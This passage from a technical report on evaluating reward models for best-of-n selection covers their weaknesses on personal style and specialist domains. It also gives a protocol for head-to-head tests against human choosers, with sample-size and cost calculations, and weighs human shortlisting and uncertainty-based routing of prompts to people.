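General reward models also do badly at judging personal taste. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a language model write many candidates for tasks such as imitating a particular user's style. Four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then picked from them. Even the best model's picks stopped improving almost immediately as the number of candidates grew, and they captured only a small part of the gain from perfect selection.

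This study scored candidates by word overlap with the text the user had written, not by a person's judgment, so a candidate could score well by happening to use the same words. Some of the missing gain was probably luck that no judge of style could have predicted. But some was predictable, because a network with at most 30 million parameters, trained on overlap scores, picked better than all four reward models on all nine datasets. One of the general reward models did better still after Ma and colleagues trained it on the same scores, so the general models were apparently large enough for the task but had learned the wrong preferences for it.

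In specialist fields, expert judges are scarce, so the labels often come from other sources. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a set of legal passages. Half of the sets lacked the passage with the answer, and the right response was to decline. Training on comparisons of such responses improved accuracy by up to 25.6 points. However, a language model labeled the responses, and no lawyer chose between them. Labels from other language models preserved 91.7% of the preferences, but models can all make the same mistake about a point of law.

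Science and programming benchmarks usually rely on answer keys and software tests. On PPE's graduate-level science questions, the best reward model preferred the correct answer in 59% of pairs, compared with 79% for math. Software tests can show that a program works, but not that a programmer would want to maintain it. These results don't show how often a reward model picks the answer a doctor, lawyer or programmer would pick. Anyone using a reward model in one of these fields needs to test it against the judgments of practicing specialists.

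### A head-to-head test

A developer can run the direct experiment described earlier, which nobody appears to have published, in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of real prompts that played no part in training the reward model.
2. Sample new candidates for each prompt from the deployed language model, using the same settings and the same n as the product.
3. Have the reward model pick one candidate, and have a person who can't see the scores pick one.
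4. When the picks differ, show both to a different person, in random order and without revealing who chose which. Let this grader call a tie.
5. On some of the prompts, also have graders compare each pick with a candidate drawn at random.

The candidate answers should be new, because stored answers from a mixture of models can be easier to tell apart, which inflates every measure of quality. The prompts should be a random sample, even if human time is short. In Landesberg's simulation, concentrating on prompts where the reward model's top scores were close made the estimate of recovery less precise. With labels for half of the prompts, the variance was twice as large as with a random half. A random tenth of the 5,000 prompts gave a usable estimate of 23%, with an interval from 17% to 29%, compared with 21% for the full set.

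The people who choose between answers must not also grade those choices. Suppose a chooser misreads answer B and picks A, while the reward model picks B. If the same person grades the pair, they may misread B again or stick to the choice they remember, and their mistake would count as a win for the human side. A chooser who likes short answers would also favor them when grading. The labelers who trained the reward model should not grade either, because the model may have learned their particular mistakes. The best graders are the product's users, or specialists whose judgment those users would trust.

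When people and the reward model pick the same candidate, there is nothing to grade, and the prompt counts as half a win for each. The final result should include these prompts, because leaving them out would exaggerate the loss that users would notice. For example, if the picks match on 40% of prompts and people's picks win 55% of the rest, people lead by 55 to 45 where the picks differ, but only by 53 to 47 overall.

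The random picks help explain a tie between people and the reward model. Both may have chosen well, or the candidates may have been so similar that the choice made no difference. In the second case, neither set of picks will beat the random ones.

A few control pairs help identify careless raters. Li and colleagues included pairs that showed the same clip twice, and their raters called all 64 of them ties.

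### How many comparisons are enough

Let p be the share of comparisons that the people's picks win, excluding ties and matching picks. If the people and the reward model choose equally well, p is 50%. Suppose the developer wants to detect a p of 55%.

With N decided comparisons, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√N. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true share has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. This gives

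0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√N

so √N = 28 and N = 784, or about 780. The number needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

| True win rate of the people's picks | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |

The developer needs more prompts than this because some won't produce a decision. Ziegler's labelers, choosing from four texts, picked the same one as each other or as a researcher about 40% of the time. If people and the reward model pick the same text that often, and graders call a tie on a tenth of the remaining prompts, only 54% of prompts produce a decision, and the test takes about 1,450 prompts.

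Most of the work is choosing a winner from the n candidates, which takes n − 1 comparisons per prompt in a knockout. The figures below for how often the reward model and people pick the same winner from 16 or 64 candidates are guesses.

| Candidates | Matching picks | Prompts | Human comparisons, choosing and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1,450 | 5,200 |
| 16 | 20% | 1,090 | 17,200 |
| 64 | 10% | 970 | 61,800 |

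Each human comparison in the Skywork-Reward-V2 data took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and Liu and colleagues estimated its cost at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the test costs roughly $500 to $3,700 with four candidates and $6,200 to $43,000 with 64. It would cost more at Lambert's minimum of a dollar per comparison, and far more with specialists.

A developer who can't afford to pay people to rank 64 candidates can compare the reward model's pick from 64 with a person's pick from four. This doesn't test which of them ranks better, but it may be closer to the real decision, because people would rarely read 64 answers in practice. Under the bell-curve formula, a reward model that is 70% accurate and chooses from 64 gains about two thirds more quality than a person who is 80% accurate and chooses from four.

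Graders' mistakes pull the result toward 50%. If graders are right 80% of the time, the people's picks must really be better in 58% of decided comparisons to win 55% of them. Taking the majority verdict of three graders per comparison would raise the observed share to 56.6%, if their mistakes are independent. The test would then need only about 450 decided comparisons. With four candidates, the total human work would fall from 5,200 comparisons to about 4,000, because people would have to choose among candidates for fewer prompts, which more than offsets the extra grading.

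The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the confidence interval rules out anything larger, because failing to find a difference does not prove that the reward model is as good as people. If the limit is a 55% win rate for people, an even split of 784 decided comparisons meets it, since the 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. If people had won 53% of the comparisons, the interval would run from 49.5% to 56.5%, which includes both no loss and a loss above the limit.

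Each important type of task needs its own result, as with the test for setting n. About 200 decided comparisons per type would probably detect a 60% win rate for people, but not a 55% one.

### Letting people choose from a shortlist

If the reward model does worse than people in the test, the developer can still use it to narrow 64 candidates down to four and have a person choose from those. The next table shows the estimated gain from this approach, calculated with the bell-curve formula, for a reward model that is right on 70% of pairs and a person who is right on 80%.

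| Who chooses | Human comparisons per prompt | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Person, from 4 random candidates | 3 | 0.83 |
| Reward model, from 64 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Person, from the reward model's top 4 of 64 | 3 | about 1.76 |
| Person, from all 64 | 63 | 1.90 |

The shortlist uses a twentieth of the human comparisons and closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the reward model and the person. This result is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that the person and the reward model make unrelated mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the person will not correct the reward model's preference for them.

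Having a person make the final choice gives some protection against overoptimization, because they can reject a flawed answer that the reward model ranked first. This protection fails if all four answers on the shortlist have the same flaw. To check for this, the developer can have people pick the best of four random candidates from outside the shortlist, then have graders compare that pick with the shortlist's winner. If the outside pick often wins, the reward model is keeping too many good answers off the shortlist.

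### Sending only some prompts to people

Another option is to let the reward model handle most prompts and send the rest to people. The obvious rule is to send people the prompts where the top two scores are close. Landesberg tested this rule with a prompted judge on 500 prompts, using stored reference labels in place of human judgments for a quarter of the prompts.

| Prompts sent to the reference judge | Average quality | Share of the possible improvement over random |
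|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest gap between the top scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest uncertainty intervals | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect selection of prompts | 0.836 | 100% |

The score gap did little better than random selection. One reason is that this particular judge often produced ties for first place, which left the rule with almost no information for selecting. The score gaps of a scalar reward model may be more useful.

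The other reason applies more widely. The benefit of asking a person is the chance that the model is wrong multiplied by the quality lost when it is. When two scores are close, the model is more likely to be wrong, but less quality may be lost because the answers may be almost equally good. Errors tend to lose more quality when the scores are far apart. In Landesberg's full dataset, the higher chance of error and the smaller loss nearly canceled out.

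Asking the judge for an uncertainty interval along with each score worked better. The intervals were too narrow, and the supposed 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but they tended to be wider on the prompts where a better choice would help most. Scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread worked about as well. The advantage may be smaller on other tasks, since the correlation between interval width and the benefit of a second opinion fell from 0.26 to 0.13 on math problems.

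In the full dataset, sending another 10% of prompts at random raised average quality by about 0.007. At that rate, random selection would have to send about 40% of prompts to match what the interval rule achieved with 25%. The actual saving in human work would be smaller than this rough estimate if people are less reliable than the reference labels.

Repeated scoring can't show how uncertain a scalar reward model is, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time. The developer can instead measure disagreement among several reward models or train one that estimates its own uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) took the second approach and sent uncertain cases to a stronger language model. This worked better than sending cases at random, both on benchmarks and in training. As future work, the paper proposes sending the most uncertain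 cases to people.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) measured how much expert labeling could be saved by using language models. The models labeled the items they were most certain about, and experts labeled the rest. GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 8%. Choosing between the two models for each item saved 42%. These percentages may not hold for best-of-n, which involves ranking answers rather than labeling items, but adding a second model with different strengths may still save more than using either model alone.

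The prompts that most need human judgment today are not always the ones where it would most improve the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* found that labeling pairs with nearly equal rewards improved reward models more efficiently than existing methods did. Such pairs are informative for training even when choosing the wrong answer would harm a user very little. HyPER, a 2025 method described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), divides training comparisons between people and AI by predicting how good the resulting reward model will be. A developer with a fixed budget for human work therefore has to divide it between correcting today's answers and improving the reward model.

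Whichever rule the developer uses, people should also review a small random sample of the prompts that the rule leaves to the reward model. Otherwise nobody will see the model's confident mistakes, which were often the serious ones in Landesberg's data.
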